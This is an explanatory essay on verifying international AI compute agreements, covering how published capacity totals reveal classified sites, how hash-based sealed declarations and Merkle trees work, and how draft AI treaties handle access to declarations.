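Outsiders could estimate the capacity of classified sites by subtracting the capacity they can identify elsewhere from a published total. Suppose a government announces that its AI data centres can use 10 gigawatts of electricity. If analysts study satellite images, planning records and company reports and find 9.4 gigawatts at commercial sites, they can conclude that the classified sites have the other 0.6 gigawatts.

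That much power is enough for 400,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. They could complete a run of 40 million chip-hours, the hypothetical limit used earlier, in about four days. The government has therefore publicly revealed the approximate size of its secret programme, even though it never mentioned the programme.

The analysts' figure would not be exact. If it could be off by 5 percent in either direction, the commercial sites would have between 8.9 and 9.9 gigawatts, leaving between 0.1 and 1.1 for the classified ones. A government should not rely on this uncertainty to hide its classified capacity, because better images and records would reduce it, even for old totals.

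The government could instead publish less precise information:

| What the government publishes | What analysts can infer about classified sites | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact AI total: 10 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | Nothing |
| A range: 9 to 12 gigawatts | Between 0 and 2.6 gigawatts | They could miss growth of up to a third |
| All data centres, for AI and other work: 40 gigawatts | Between 0 and 1.6 gigawatts | They cannot see ordinary sites switching to AI |
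| Exact AI total, one year late: 10 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts a year ago | They do not know that the total is now 15 gigawatts |

A range works only if it is wide enough to include the figure analysts can already see. If the government had published a range of 9.5 to 10.5 gigawatts, readers would have known that at least 0.1 gigawatts was classified. The two sides should also fix the ranges in advance, so that neither can choose one that makes it look better. Even then, a total that moves into the next range reveals information. If the government reported 12 to 15 gigawatts while analysts could see only 11.3, readers would know that at least 0.7 gigawatts was classified.

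The broader category in the third row hides the classified sites among ordinary computing. The example assumes that analysts can narrow the capacity of non-AI data centres only to between 29 and 31 gigawatts. The broader category has a serious drawback, because a government could convert 3 gigawatts of ordinary capacity to AI without changing the published figure.

Delaying publication hides only changes made after the date of the figures. Analysts could compare the old total with satellite images from the same date and still get 0.6 gigawatts for the classified sites. They would not learn that those sites had since grown to, say, 1.5 gigawatts. If a government's secret programme stayed the same size, waiting a year would hide almost nothing.

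Another solution is to publish a total for commercial sites only and clearly label it as such. This reveals nothing about the classified sites, but other countries might then greatly overestimate their size. A range that covers both commercial and classified sites at least sets an upper limit.

The treaty partner would receive an exact total and a list of commercial sites, so it could do the same subtraction without satellite images and learn the combined size of the classified sites. Here the leak is useful, because the partner needs to know whether the chips at those sites could carry out a banned run. A government that cannot let its rival learn even that combined size is probably not ready for an agreement that limits training.

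### How a government could hand over a sealed list

A government might be willing to commit itself to a complete list of sites before it is willing to show that list to anyone. It could do this with a cryptographic hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number called the file's digital fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its fingerprint.

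The government writes its list, calculates the list's fingerprint and gives its rival only the fingerprint. When the government later shows the list, the rival calculates the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, the list has not changed.

Short entries need extra protection. If an entry said only "Site 6: 40,000 chips", a rival could calculate the fingerprint for every number of chips up to a million and see which one matched. The government therefore adds a long secret random number to each entry, which makes guessing hopeless.

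With a single fingerprint for the whole file, the government would have to reveal the entire list to prove anything about one site. A Merkle tree avoids this. The government gives each site its own fingerprint, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one number remains.

The following example has eight sites and uses two-digit fingerprints. Combining two fingerprints means multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. Sites 1 and 2 have the fingerprints 12 and 47, which give 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, so their combined fingerprint is 65.

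| Level | Fingerprints, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Sites 1 to 8 | 12, 47, 85, 31, 61, 24, 09, 73 |
| Pairs of sites | 65, 72, 51, 38 |
| Groups of four sites | 99, 19 |
| Whole list | 30 |

The government hands over only the number 30. A year later, it agrees to open the entry for site 6. It shows the rival that entry with its random number, along with three fingerprints: 61 for site 5, 38 for sites 7 and 8, and 99 for sites 1 to 4. The rival then makes four calculations:

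1. The entry for site 6 gives 24.
2. Combining 61 and 24 gives 51.
3. Combining 51 and 38 gives 19.
4. Combining 99 and 19 gives 30, which matches the number it received a year ago.

The rival now knows that this entry was on the original list but has learned nothing about what is at the other seven sites. If the government had altered the entry so that its fingerprint became 25, the last calculation would have given 77. The method also works for long lists, since opening one entry takes three extra fingerprints for eight sites and only ten for 1,024.

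This two-digit formula would be useless in practice, because a cheat could quickly find a false entry that also gave 24. Real fingerprints are often 256 bits long. Finding two files with the same fingerprint by trial and error would then take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 39 digits.

### The 2019 escrow proposal

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies this method to North Korea. American negotiators had asked for a complete declaration of the country's nuclear sites and materials, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would become a target list if the talks failed. The three researchers suggested that North Korean diplomats could arrive with a single cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration on a piece of paper and reveal the entries one at a time as the talks progressed.

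Two of them, Glaser and Philippe, had already proposed a similar method for warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). They noted that most states were still reluctant to make the basic declarations that a limit on all warheads would need.

The 2019 version has an entry for every point on a map. The researchers laid a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, spaced one minute of latitude or longitude apart. They expected only 100 to 200 of these to be real sites, and the remaining entries would state that nothing was there. The United States could ask about a suspicious location, and North Korea could open that entry without revealing the others.

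In a layered declaration by North Korea, the outer layer of each entry might give the type of site and its coordinates, and an inner layer the number of warheads and missiles. North Korea could open the outer layer first and leave the inner one sealed until just before an inspection. An AI declaration could work the same way, with a data centre's location in the outer layer and its chips and training runs in inner layers.

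The researchers also proposed safeguards against cheating with the fingerprints themselves. The entries would include a random number from the other side, to prove that the state had not prepared them before receiving the number. In later declarations, the state would digitally sign each new fingerprint and include the previous one, so it could not replace earlier fingerprints undetected.

Hash functions can also fail. Researchers showed that an older one, SHA-1, was unsafe by producing two different documents with the same fingerprint. To guard against this, the two governments could combine two functions, with each government choosing one it trusted. The combination would be secure as long as either function was.

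### What a sealed list cannot prove

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the list, but not that the list was true. If the list gives 40,000 chips for site 6 and the site has 60,000, all four calculations will still work, and only inspectors who count the chips can find the lie.

If one of the eight entries is false and inspectors check three at random, they have a 37.5 percent chance of checking the false one. Philippe and colleagues accept that North Korea might want to choose the order itself and begin with sites that were already known or less sensitive. The first inspections would then be much weaker evidence about the remaining sites, because a cheating state would leave its false entries until last.

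The list may also be incomplete, because a government could build a ninth data centre and never declare it. With the map version, the government would have had to state that nothing was at that location, so inspectors who found the site could prove the declaration false. But they would have to find it first, and satellites are less likely to notice a few thousand chips in an ordinary building than to notice a missile base.

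Opening a few entries also doesn't reveal the total. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing it. A government could use one to show that its sealed entries added up to no more than 2 million chips. The proof would not show that the entries matched the chips the government actually had.

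A sealed list of AI chips would be harder to maintain than the one proposed for North Korea's weapons. That plan asked the country not to move weapons between sites, and satellites could watch for movement. AI companies install and replace chips all the time, and no government would freeze its AI industry to keep a list accurate. Each government would therefore have to submit a new fingerprint every few months and report large transfers in between.

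A sealed list also shifts power towards the government that makes it. When Russia stopped sending data in 2023, the United States still had twelve years of Russian declarations. If Russia had handed over only fingerprints and then refused to open any more entries, the United States would have had little information. Sealing is therefore a poor choice for commercial data centres that inspectors need to visit regularly, but a reasonable one for classified facilities, where the alternative may be no declaration at all.

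### Who sees declarations in draft AI treaties?

Scher and colleagues propose unusually detailed rules on access. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing and require every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be kept in a declared facility. A council whose first members would be the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would carry it out.

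Every member state would give the technical body a register of these chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Members would also report each medium-sized training run, including its code and data, before starting it. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run on site and could not take any data away.

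The technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so the two countries with the most to lose from a leak would be entitled to each other's full declarations. Other members would have no such right, although the council could share sensitive information with members it invited to its discussions.

The draft is not entirely consistent about who can access models. The technical body could demand copies of a model during and after training. Under one article, members will not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Another article requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives that is relevant to compliance. Read literally, that requirement could cover the model itself. Negotiators would have to state which article prevails.

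For sites that matter to national security, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the agreement easier for militaries to accept, but warn that other members may think it unfair. A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision.

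Under this procedure, the council can approve an inspection only by consensus. With the United States and China as its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory, which would make a "closed until challenged" tier of little use.

The draft would give the public very little information. It does not provide for regular publication of chip totals. The technical body could release detailed information from its reviews of models if its director-general thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The United States or China might be able to block such a release, since each has a veto over the body's decisions.

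An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), takes some of its principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives every member access to the others' declarations. If an AI treaty did the same, many more governments could check the figures, but leaks would also be more likely.

### Does an AI agreement need a public tier?

Some agreements can work without a public tier. American and Russian notices of missile launches do not need to be public to prevent a false alarm, and messages on the planned US–China channel for AI incidents would not need to be either. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund quoted in the Straits Times, thinks the real questions are whether the text defines an incident and who is at each end of the channel.

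Governments can also declare less when their declarations will be published, which was the best argument for keeping New START's detailed warhead numbers secret. Washington is already cautious about sharing information on AI with China, and would probably be more cautious about publishing it. After the September 2026 summit, President Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

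The objection that published totals might encourage a race is not very strong, because companies already advertise their largest data centres and analysts add them up. If one country announced 10 gigawatts and the other 6, politicians in the second would have a simple number to catch up with, but an official range would often be less dramatic than the estimates it replaced.

The argument for a public tier is much stronger when an agreement also restricts countries that do not receive the confidential data. The MIRI draft, for example, would let members use force, as a last resort, against a data centre they believed was being used to develop superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The attacker would have to publish a statement identifying its target as soon as security allowed. Other governments would want to see some evidence before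 they agreed to such a rule, not only after an attack.

Both governments might also prefer to keep a violation quiet, for example if Washington discovered a minor Chinese one during trade talks. Legislators with security clearances could object, but only in private. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties struggle to verify what intelligence agencies find, so a public accusation without public data would persuade few people.

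Outsiders could help check the declarations, although less than they did with missiles. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as useful additions to stronger methods. Analysts could notice if a country's published range was too low for the data centres they could see.

A state could also make itself easier to check without a treaty partner. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes how a government might promise to limit its deployed silo-based missiles and seal a declaration of which silos were empty. A public random number generator would choose some silos, and the government would open them to satellite view to show that they were empty. The AI version would be weaker because satellites cannot count chips inside a building.

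A public tier could start with a range for total computing power and the fingerprint of the full declaration. The fingerprint would reveal nothing by itself, but it would let anyone check entries that the government declassified later. When the Pentagon published 48 years of stockpile figures in 2010, readers had no fingerprints from those years to check the figures against, so they had to trust that the figures matched the original records.
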